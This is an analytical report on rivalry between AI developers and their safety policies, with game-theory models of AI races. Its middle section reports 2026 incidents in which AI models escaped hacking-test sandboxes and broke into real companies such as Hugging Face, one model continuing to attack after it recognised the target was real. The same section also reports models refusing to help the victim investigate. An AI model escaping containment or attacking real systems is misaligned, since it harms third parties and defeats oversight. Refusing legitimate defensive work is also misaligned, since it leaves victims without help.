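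The danger was at least partly real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no model had completed it before. However, researchers at the security company Aisle found that widely available models could already discover some of the flaws that Mythos had found. Neither result establishes Anthropic's motive, because a sincere warning can also help sales.

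OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. A rival would have learned little from this about which company was ahead, because even if both models really succeeded a quarter of the time, their scores would differ by at least one success in about four out of five such comparisons.

In February, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gave invited organisations models with fewer restrictions for defensive work. Two days after the Mythos announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. The story first suggested that OpenAI was restricting the release of its next general model, as Anthropic had done, and Axios had to correct it because the cybersecurity product was separate from that model.

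On April 14, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called it OpenAI's answer to Mythos and admitted he had missed the February programme. Someone who knew only the April announcements could easily have thought OpenAI had devised its policy in a week.

The biggest remaining difference was how many people got access. Anthropic let about 40 organisations use Mythos. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* says OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, although GPT-5.4-Cyber went to a more limited group at first. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders in May but still blocked them from using it to write malware or steal credentials.

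Whatever Altman thought of Anthropic's motives, OpenAI didn't take Anthropic's warning as a reason to drop its own restrictions. The companies openly disagreed about how widely to share a dangerous tool, and each could see what the other was doing. Competition may well have hurried OpenAI's announcement, but that could have happened without OpenAI misreading Anthropic.

By June, government restrictions had created another way to misread a developer. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that export controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI was able to release an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's model scored 85.6 percent on a test of reproducing known software flaws, and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. It was unclear why the government had treated the companies differently. A foreign rival who saw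 only that Anthropic was withholding its model might have credited the company with a decision that officials had made.

### How four companies disclosed their incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models escaped the closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and concluded that Hugging Face might have the answers to their hacking test. OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

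Anthropic, Meta and Google later made similar announcements. All three had used Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) and The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

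| Developer | When it learned of the incidents | When the public learned | How it described them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 23–24 | July 30 | An operational failure: testers told the models they had no internet access, but they did |
| Meta | Late July, from Irregular | About a week after Anthropic's announcement | A "misconfiguration" during testing |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | September 18, after questions from the Wall Street Journal | The model stopped in all three cases, and Google told the companies affected |

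*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Irregular had confirmed the breaches in its tests were all part of the same issue. Anyone following the news would have seen them as one company after another losing control of its models. OpenAI had incidents in those tests too, in addition to the break-in at Hugging Face. Constantin argues that the story would be about what models can do if four labs had each lost control of one, but that a single badly configured test environment makes it a story about managing a supplier.

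The companies also had different ideas about what to disclose. Anthropic published its findings six days after identifying the incidents. Google waited about seven weeks after Irregular told it. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Auch Google-KI Gemini ist aus Testsystemen ausgebrochen* reports that Google said it had not told the public because no harm had been done, and argued that its safeguards had worked because the model stopped once it recognised it was in real companies' systems. An expert interviewed by the Wall Street Journal thought Google should have spoken up anyway.

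During those seven weeks, a rival that relied on public announcements could have concluded that Google was better at keeping its models inside their tests. That false belief about Google's safeguards would have come from a difference in disclosure rules that outsiders did not know about. This is the clearest support for the second premise among these episodes, but none of the reports identifies a rival that drew the conclusion or acted on it.

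A well-informed outsider could avoid being misled. In July, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, said he suspected that other leading companies had had incidents they had not detected or disclosed (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests*). He was right about Google. Rivals that used the same testing company had even more reason to be suspicious.

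Incident counts can also mislead because some companies search harder than others. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried this risk independently, a company that checked only 1,000 would have about a 96 percent chance of finding nothing. It could then truthfully report no known incidents and look safer than Anthropic. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, said that Anthropic found its hacks "because they started looking for them" (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

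The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, more thorough search in which Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of possible security incidents.

Anthropic did not know about the first three incidents either until its July review, so no disclosure rule would have let a rival learn about them in June. Developers sometimes misjudge a rival because the rival has not yet discovered the relevant facts itself.

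Anthropic also distinguished its incidents from the break-in at Hugging Face. It described its own as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that people had set up the test badly and the models had not been pursuing goals of their own. The distinction is partly fair, because Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection that someone had left open, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw. But one of Anthropic's models carried on attacking after it had recognised that its target was real, and Anthropic conceded that another had gone to lengths that "fall short of ideal behavior". Anthropic's comparison also leaves out OpenAI's incidents in Irregular's tests, which OpenAI attributed to the same kind of misunderstanding about internet access. The two companies' testing therefore had more in common than the comparison suggests.

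Hugging Face had trouble predicting one company's safeguards. When it tried to use Anthropic's models to investigate the attack, the models refused because their safeguards treated studying an attack the same as launching one. Hugging Face turned to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. Even if it had known that Anthropic was strict about hacking, it could not have predicted from that alone that the models would refuse to help the victim of an attack.

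Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its own records and stopped all its hacking tests. It later urged other labs to conduct similar reviews. Anthropic became more careful after accurate news of a rival's failure, but the worry about misreading is that false news will make a developer less careful.

### One statement, several expectations

People can also misread one another when they use the same words. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down in future and did not call for a pause now.

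They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. A rival might take such a list to mean that these companies would slow down together if they could, but the signatories' personal comments suggest that they wanted quite different things:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that "we must coordinate to slow down".
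- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.
- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, and hoped that the rules would not become excessive.
- John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped that the labs would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, even before the government got involved.

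If the tools existed and governments proposed to halve the speed of AI development for a year, then, going by their comments, Gao would probably support the proposal, Sawyer might well oppose it, and Achiam would want to see the details first. A company that had taken all three signatures as support for slowing down would be surprised by these responses.

The organisers published comments beside the statement, which gave readers a way to avoid the mistake. But only 76 of the 1,171 signatories had comments there. The comments were also personal, so a rival can learn little about what OpenAI would do, even from Gao's.

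Schulman valued the statement because it could create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that coordination may be necessary, knows that the others know, and so on. This could help if developers are in an assurance game. But if people sign for different reasons, they may gain confidence in one another without agreeing to anything specific.

There is no sign that a company misread the statement and changed its conduct as a result, but the meaning of "pacing" remained vague. After Amodei proposed pacing in September, Altman supported the idea and explained that it did not mean stopping. He wrote that progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. That wording could describe a slowdown of 5 percent or 80 percent.

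### Perhaps they understand each other well enough

On another view, the companies read each other quite accurately and race because the first one with a popular product gets customers, investors and staff.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each correctly noticed that the other was succeeding at something and pursued it too. Reuters reported that Amodei moved researchers to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, in about late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, and that OpenAI put more resources into its coding product after Anthropic did well with Claude Code. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, told Reuters that when either company releases something new, people bet that the other will soon follow.

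Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI also pressed their financial advisers for information about the other company's plans to sell shares to the public, and some banks put up internal barriers to stop leaks. Anthropic then announced its confidential filing on June 1, 2026, and OpenAI followed a week later.

Google's response to ChatGPT is another example. Google launched its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, and the AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says ChatGPT's release probably pushed others to deploy. Millions of people were using ChatGPT, so Google could hardly have been mistaken about its existence.

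The ChatGPT launch and the Mythos case can both be explained without any confusion about safety standards. Before launching ChatGPT, OpenAI heard that a competitor had a chatbot. The competitor did have one, and OpenAI released its own first. In the Mythos case, OpenAI soon had a model of roughly similar ability and offered it to more customers.

But racing for profit and misreading a rival can happen together. How much a company gains by moving quickly depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. A developer that knows its competitor will wait six months can test for another month and still be first, while one that expects a launch next week may feel it has no time to. A developer can also be right about a rival's product and wrong about its plans, as OpenAI may have been in 2022. *Pacing the Frontier* does not settle the matter either. Its signatories say no company wants to slow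 down alone, which would be true both in a prisoner's dilemma and in an assurance game where trust is low.

On current evidence, the profit explanation accounts for more of the known cases. The 2026 disclosures show that different rules can mislead outsiders, but not that a developer has acted on a resulting mistake. The launch of ChatGPT remains the best candidate for a misreading that changed a rival's conduct, but it rests on press accounts in which four unnamed people recall that Altman was in a hurry. Notes or messages from November 2022 might reveal whether he expected Anthropic to release Claude that winter or just wanted to launch first.

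## Rules that depend on what rivals do

Some developers have adopted policies under which a false belief about a rival could make them less careful, even if they follow the policy exactly. For example, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with poor protection, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when its rivals are close behind.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

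OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line the next day.

There is a reasonable argument for the clause. Suppose a rival has released a model that will help anyone break into a hospital's computers. Attackers whom OpenAI turns away can use that model, so OpenAI's safeguards now prevent fewer attacks but inconvenience honest customers as much as before.

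OpenAI set itself four conditions for lowering a safeguard:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival's system is dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its own safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to back this up.

The last condition limits how far a spiral can go, as long as each developer judges the others' safeguards correctly. Suppose OpenAI protects a dangerous model to level 8 on a ten-point scale, while a rival stops at 4. OpenAI could drop to 5. Even if the rival had the same clause, the clause wouldn't let it go lower, because it would have to stay above OpenAI's 5.

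Now suppose the rival is really at 8 too, but OpenAI mistakenly puts it at 4. OpenAI again drops to 5. The rival correctly sees that OpenAI is now less careful than itself, and under the same clause it may drop to 6. If it does, both companies will have weaker safeguards, although neither was careless to begin with. OpenAI's duty to announce the change would help, since the rival could object that OpenAI had its facts wrong.

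OpenAI could confirm a rival's carelessness more easily if the rival's model is public, because it could try to trick the model into giving forbidden help and see how often that works. But the clause also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, which OpenAI cannot test.

The same framework also lets rivals affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, along with "any public evidence" of the safeguards on those models. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce when this changes a decision. If a rival had good safeguards but did not publicize them, the group could overestimate the existing risk and approve weaker safeguards for OpenAI's model without the rival ever knowing.

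OpenAI was not using the rival clause when it announced changes in August 2026, since all the changes described in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) made the company stricter.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to delay training or release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped that promise for times when it has no significant lead over a competitor. The new version includes an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

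The old pledge was less firm than it looked, because Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Although the policy was public, a rival could easily have misread it and relied on Anthropic to stop alone if it had to.

Anthropic had two main reasons for the change, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic feared that if it slowed down to build safeguards and others did not, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would be less able to do safety research. It also thought the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause. If Anthropic had avoided such a declaration, rivals who trusted its declarations could have underestimated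 its models.

This is the closest known case of a leading developer loosening a rule because of what it expected its rivals to do. It is hard to say whether Anthropic misjudged them. OpenAI's pause in September 2026, which weakened its competitive position according to People Matters (2026), suggests that at least one rival was willing to hold back alone for a while. But the pause came seven months later, and Anthropic may well have been right about its rivals in February.

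In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the gap between American developers seldom exceeds a few months and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a lead has to be longer than a few months to count as significant, Anthropic will seldom have one over its American rivals.

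Pausing also reduces a developer's lead. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. For a company three months ahead, that is nearly half its lead, and the next time it considers pausing, it will have less of the advantage that its promise depends on. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, Amodei also thinks Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Claude Mythos Preview from February to June.

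Anthropic announced the November delay without citing any specific incident, so dropping the old pledge did not stop it from delaying. But Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the document it filed before selling shares to the public, where a false statement carries legal risk. A rival willing to slow down only if Anthropic did would want better evidence.

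### What a developer has to know

Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's test of what a model would "uniquely enable", as quoted by METR, also seems to depend on what other companies have released.

| Developer | What can loosen its rule | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
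| OpenAI | A rival's dangerous model lacks comparable safeguards | What the model can do and how well its safeguards work |
| Anthropic | Anthropic has no significant lead | How capable rivals' best models are, including unreleased ones |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Which protections they use |
| Meta | Attackers can already do the same thing another way | What other available models and tools make possible |

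The size of Anthropic's lead is probably the hardest of these facts to establish, because it depends on models that only their developers have seen. If Anthropic thinks a rival is one month behind when the rival is eight months behind, Anthropic may go ahead with a model that it would otherwise have promised to hold back. The rival's safety record doesn't affect this condition, so even a very careful company can free Anthropic from its promise by catching up.

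The errors are also likely to be biased. A company that wants to release a model has a motive to believe that its rival is careless or close behind, so it may accept weaker evidence for this than for the opposite.

A promise that depends on what every rival does is especially fragile. Tech Trenches describes an earlier pledge by Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept". Even if every rival did slow down, Anthropic would have to recognise that they had. With five rivals and a 5 percent chance of misjudging each, it would misjudge at least one about 23 percent of the time.

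### How one mistake echoes

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs to a tournament in which they played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against each other. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. OpenAI's clause resembles a cautious version of tit for tat, since OpenAI starts with strong safeguards and may weaken them if a rival's are weak.

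Tit for tat works badly when developers make mistakes. Suppose developers A and B both follow it, and both hold back until March, when A wrongly concludes that B has raced. In April A races and B holds back. In May they swap, because each copies what the other did in April, and in June they swap again. They keep alternating until another mistake leads them both to hold back or both to race.

In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report, each developer got 3 when both held back. When only one raced, it got 4 and the other got 0, so developers that swap these roles every month average 2 each. In the long run, both hold back in only a quarter of the rounds, however rare the mistakes are.

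Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod compared some remedies in a 1995 paper. One is generosity, which means letting some defections go unanswered. Another is contrition, which means not hitting back against retaliation that your own mistake provoked. Both did well in their tournament, where the mistakes were moves a player didn't intend. Contrition is much less useful against misreading, because a developer that has misread its rival doesn't know it has made a mistake and so doesn't know to accept the retaliation.

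Generosity has limits too, because a player that forgives everything invites cheating. Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem in 1984 with a model of cartels whose members can see the market price but not how much the others sell. A low price may mean that somebody has cheated, or only that demand was weak. The firms respond with a price war of limited length and then cooperate again. Nobody in the model cheats, and the firms know this, but they still have to fight occasional price wars because cheating would be profitable if they didn't.

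OpenAI's clause has no such time limit. It is also a poor punishment. A price war hurts the firm that cheated, but when a developer responds to a careless rival by weakening its own safeguards, much of the harm falls on the public.

### False alarms over two years

Even a small error rate can make a false alarm likely over time. Suppose two careful developers each assess the other once a quarter, with a 5 percent chance each time of wrongly judging the other careless. Over two years they make 16 assessments. The chance that all of them are right is 0.95^16, or about 44 percent, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 56 percent.

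They could try to reduce this by making better assessments or by waiting for a second bad one before they react.

| Error rate per assessment | When a developer reacts | Chance of a false alarm in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | After one bad assessment | 56% |
| 2.5% | After one bad assessment | 33% |
| 5% | After two in a row | 3% |

Waiting does far more than halving the error rate, and it requires no improvement in testing.

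The drawback of the patient rule is a slower response to a rival that really is careless. If a developer notices real carelessness 90 percent of the time, it reacts after an average of 1.1 quarters under the quick rule and 2.3 under the patient one. If it notices only half the time, the averages are 2 and 6 quarters, a difference of a full year. Companies with poor information about each other therefore face the worst choice, because they have more false alarms to avoid and lose more time by avoiding them.

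The 5 percent error rate is invented, and treating the errors as independent is optimistic, because a developer that misunderstands its rival's policy in March will probably still misunderstand it in June. Suppose the error rate is still 5 percent overall, but half of all wrong assessments are followed by another wrong one the next quarter. The chance of a false alarm is then 19 percent under the patient rule and 38 percent under the quick rule, so waiting still helps, but much less than when errors are independent.

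The figures are also based on the assumption that a single false alarm ends restraint permanently. If the developers instead dropped their restraint for one quarter after each false alarm and then resumed it, without further retaliation, they would be unrestrained in about one quarter out of ten.

### How a little doubt can end restraint

Restraint can also collapse without anyone making a mistake, as Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed in a 2004 paper on arms races. In their model, almost every player would prefer that nobody armed, but there is a small chance that the other player will arm whatever happens. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium is for everybody to arm.

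Fear of rivals could lead every AI developer to race, as in this example with invented numbers. Two percent of developers will race whatever they expect of their rivals. Another 5 percent are so nervous that they will race if there is even a 2 percent chance that their rival will. The chance of facing a racing rival is then 7 percent, which is enough to make the next 10 percent race. That raises the chance to 17 percent, which leads another 20 percent to race, and at 37 percent all the others race too, although 98 percent of developers would have held back if they had been sure their rival would do the same.

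The collapse depends on how many nervous developers there are. If only 1 percent of developers started racing at a risk of 2 percent, the share racing would rise to 3 percent and stop, because the next group races only once the risk reaches 7 percent.

Baliga and Sjöström also found that cheap talk, meaning non-binding statements that anyone can make freely, can almost remove the danger if there are few enough aggressive players. Talk can get the moderately nervous players to identify themselves, so the rest no longer have to worry that any given rival might be one of them. It does not expose aggressive players, who will claim to be peaceful like everyone else. Players could also ignore the talk, in which case nothing changes.

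On this view, a statement such as *Pacing the Frontier* might do more good than one would expect of a non-binding document. But this holds only if nearly all developers would prefer mutual restraint. If many would race regardless, such statements will not keep careful developers from falling behind.

### Simulated developers in a race

Tit for tat looks less useful when the race has a finish line. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated a population of 100 developers that race in pairs to build a powerful AI system. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is faster and cheaper, but it can lead to a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings, and the risk grows with the share of rounds in which the developer worked unsafely. Developers can always be safe, always be unsafe, or play tit for tat, and they tend to copy whichever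 strategy earns the most.

The results depend on how much faster unsafe work is (s) and on the risk of disaster for a developer that always works unsafely (p). When the finish is near and the prize B is large, gains other than the prize hardly matter. Two safe developers reach the end after W rounds and split the prize, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p, so each expects (1 − p)sB/(2W) per round. Both are better off working safely if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent when unsafe work is one and a half times as fast.

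It takes a greater risk to deter a single developer from working unsafely. Suppose the developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it works safely, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it works unsafely and avoids disaster, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and gets it sooner. Working safely is then the better choice only if p, the risk of disaster, is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent at the same speed as before.

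Between 33 and 78 percent, the developers would all be better off if they all acted safely, but they drift towards acting unsafely. Adding tit for tat does not change this, probably because a developer that waits to see its rival cut corners is already half a step behind, and copying the rival only stops the gap from growing. In a very long race, where the gains along the way matter more than the prize, tit for tat does better than unconditional safety as long as unsafe developers are unlikely to get caught.

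Han and colleagues also found that when the risk is below 33 percent in a short race, making everyone work safely leaves the developers worse off. This conclusion calls for caution because a real disaster could also hurt people who had no chance of winning the prize. In the main version of the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, and the thresholds stay the same when the racers share the damage.

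### Real people in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company competing with one other company, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. The table shows what a participant earned in a round.

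| Participant's choice | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 step |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 steps |

From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split them. But a winner or tied player who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for someone who had always played Unsafe, and half that for someone who had played it half the time.

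Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each earn about 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 61 in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. Even in the 90 percent group, participants often chose Unsafe.

The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, and these failed. They expected less corner-cutting at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, but found almost no difference. Nor did a participant's general appetite for risk predict what he would do. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, cut corners somewhat more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the regressions and the discussion agree on this one.)

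The strongest of the other patterns the researchers looked for involved the opponent's last move. In their main analyses, participants whose opponent had just played Unsafe had roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times the odds of playing Unsafe themselves. Someone who would otherwise play Unsafe half the time would then play it about 65 to 70 percent of the time. Playing Unsafe earned a participant the same extra 1.4 units whatever the opponent did in that round, so the round's payoff doesn't explain the copying. Participants may have wanted to protect their chance of the prize or to retaliate.

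The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence that falling behind affects players' choices is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third in one of the full analyses (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for first-round choices, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

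Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory. Researchers who search for patterns after their predictions fail are likely to find some by chance. The effect of the opponent's last move is less likely to be an accident than the effect of falling behind, because it appears in all the main analyses that include it. But in the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, this effect shrank to 1.3 times the odds and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The researchers also warn against treating it as causal, since each player's choices depend on everything that has happened in the game so far.

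To explain the results, the researchers extended the 2019 model with a fourth strategy, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent. In the simulations, always playing Unsafe does best at 10 percent risk, the new strategy does best at 60 percent, and ordinary tit for tat does best at 90 percent. The model reproduces the general pattern of corner-cutting across the three groups, but it fits well only when the simulated players behave quite randomly. This fit is modest support for the model, because there were only three groups to match and the amount of randomness was free to vary.

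The participants were also very different from people who run AI companies. About 44 percent were from South Africa, they played for a few rounds, and nobody else suffered if they cut corners. An executive has months to think, and has lawyers and a board to answer to.

The most important limitation for the claim about misreading is that the game always showed participants their opponent's last move, earnings, risk and progress correctly. So the experiment suggests that people respond to real carelessness by being careless themselves. They would probably respond the same way to carelessness they only imagined, since they would not know the difference. Researchers could test this by occasionally giving some participants a false report of the opponent's move, and letting half of them pay a small fee to check it before they respond.

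## Does knowing more about a rival make a race safer?

Unlike the participants in that experiment, real developers have to guess how far ahead or behind they are. Researchers have built several models of technology races that vary what the racers know. The oldest suggests that knowing more makes a race more dangerous, although one might expect it to make developers more careful.

### A race in which ignorance is safest

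*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

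A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.0 and team B has 0.8, both know this, and enmity is 0.5, which means each team values a rival's success half as much as its own. In equilibrium the stronger team wins, and its safety equals its lead divided by enmity, Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. A's safety is therefore 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. To beat A, B would have to reduce its own safety below 0.2, which would leave it with a less than 20 percent chance of success. B does just as well by losing, because A has a 40 percent chance of success and B gets half the value of that success. If A were any more careful, B would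 do better by cutting its own safety enough to win.

A lead of 0.5 would be large enough for A to be completely safe, but with a lead of 0.05 the chance of disaster would be 90 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. A higher μ means that capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

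| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.8 | 20% | 64% | 49% |

A race is always safest when the teams know nothing. A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation. Cutting safety a little will probably not change who wins, but it makes the team's AI more dangerous whenever the team does win. A team that knows more can cut safety when doing so is most useful.

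A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. When teams know everyone's capabilities, the winner is reckless whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong they both are. As μ grows, the chance that two teams are both weak shrinks faster than the chance that they are close, so full knowledge is the most dangerous condition in the middle row. Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception, shown in the bottom row. If enmity and μ are both low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

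Developers that test their own models cannot return to complete ignorance, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. They also doubted that anyone could do much to control what the teams know.

Information can have negative value when people react to each other, a point that *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) traces to Thomas Schelling in 1960. In the paper's example, an AI system knows whether a defender is strong or weak. If the defender is strong, the AI has an incentive to prove it to a possible attacker, who then stays away. The attacker can therefore take silence as a sign of weakness, and on average the defender is worse off than if the AI had known nothing. The AI could avoid this by committing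 in advance to say nothing. A developer that publishes only its good test results has a similar problem, since rivals may interpret its silence about the next model as bad news.

However, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) found that firms pledging to give away part of any enormous profits would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. The paper added this pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, so it works like a reduction in enmity. If A and B in the earlier example both promise half the prize to causes they value 80 percent as much as money they keep, enmity effectively falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and A's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72.

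### How much a small lead matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their model of two states, performance is again capability minus safety, but the better performer is only more likely to win. How much more likely depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 5 and 98 percent when m is 20.

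When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. The net effect depends on decisiveness (m), which is how strongly a lead in capability affects the chance of winning. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, making capabilities public reduces the risk when m is below about 6 and increases it above that. At the turning point, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time.

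States that know they are close to their rivals are most tempted to cut corners on safety, so they change their behaviour most when luck makes doing so less useful. A state that knows its own weakness but not its rival's strength is slower to change, because it is probably still behind and cutting corners still looks like its best hope.

High decisiveness does not always make secrecy much safer. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent at the same enmity and μ, whether or not states know each other's capabilities.

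Decisiveness is hard to measure, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as researchers become more certain about what will work. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and they became more secretive and more willing to take risks. If AI research follows the same pattern, openness about capability would help most early on, when developers may see little need for it.

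*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar curve for two countries. When both pause, the leader's chance of winning depends on its lead divided by the uncertainty about the technology, so doubling the lead and the uncertainty leaves that chance unchanged. A country that learned only the size of its rival's lead would not know how likely it was to lose.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply their model to the Cold War, interpreting the missile race as a response to an unproven boast and the space race as a response to public proof. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rapidly built up its own arsenal. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Also in October 1957, the Soviets launched Sputnik,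 proving they could put a satellite into orbit. The Americans were close behind and launched their own within four months.

In the missile case, a misreading did change a rival's conduct, but a bluff caused the misreading, not a difference in safety standards. The case also supports the model only weakly, because building more missiles is different from building them less safely.

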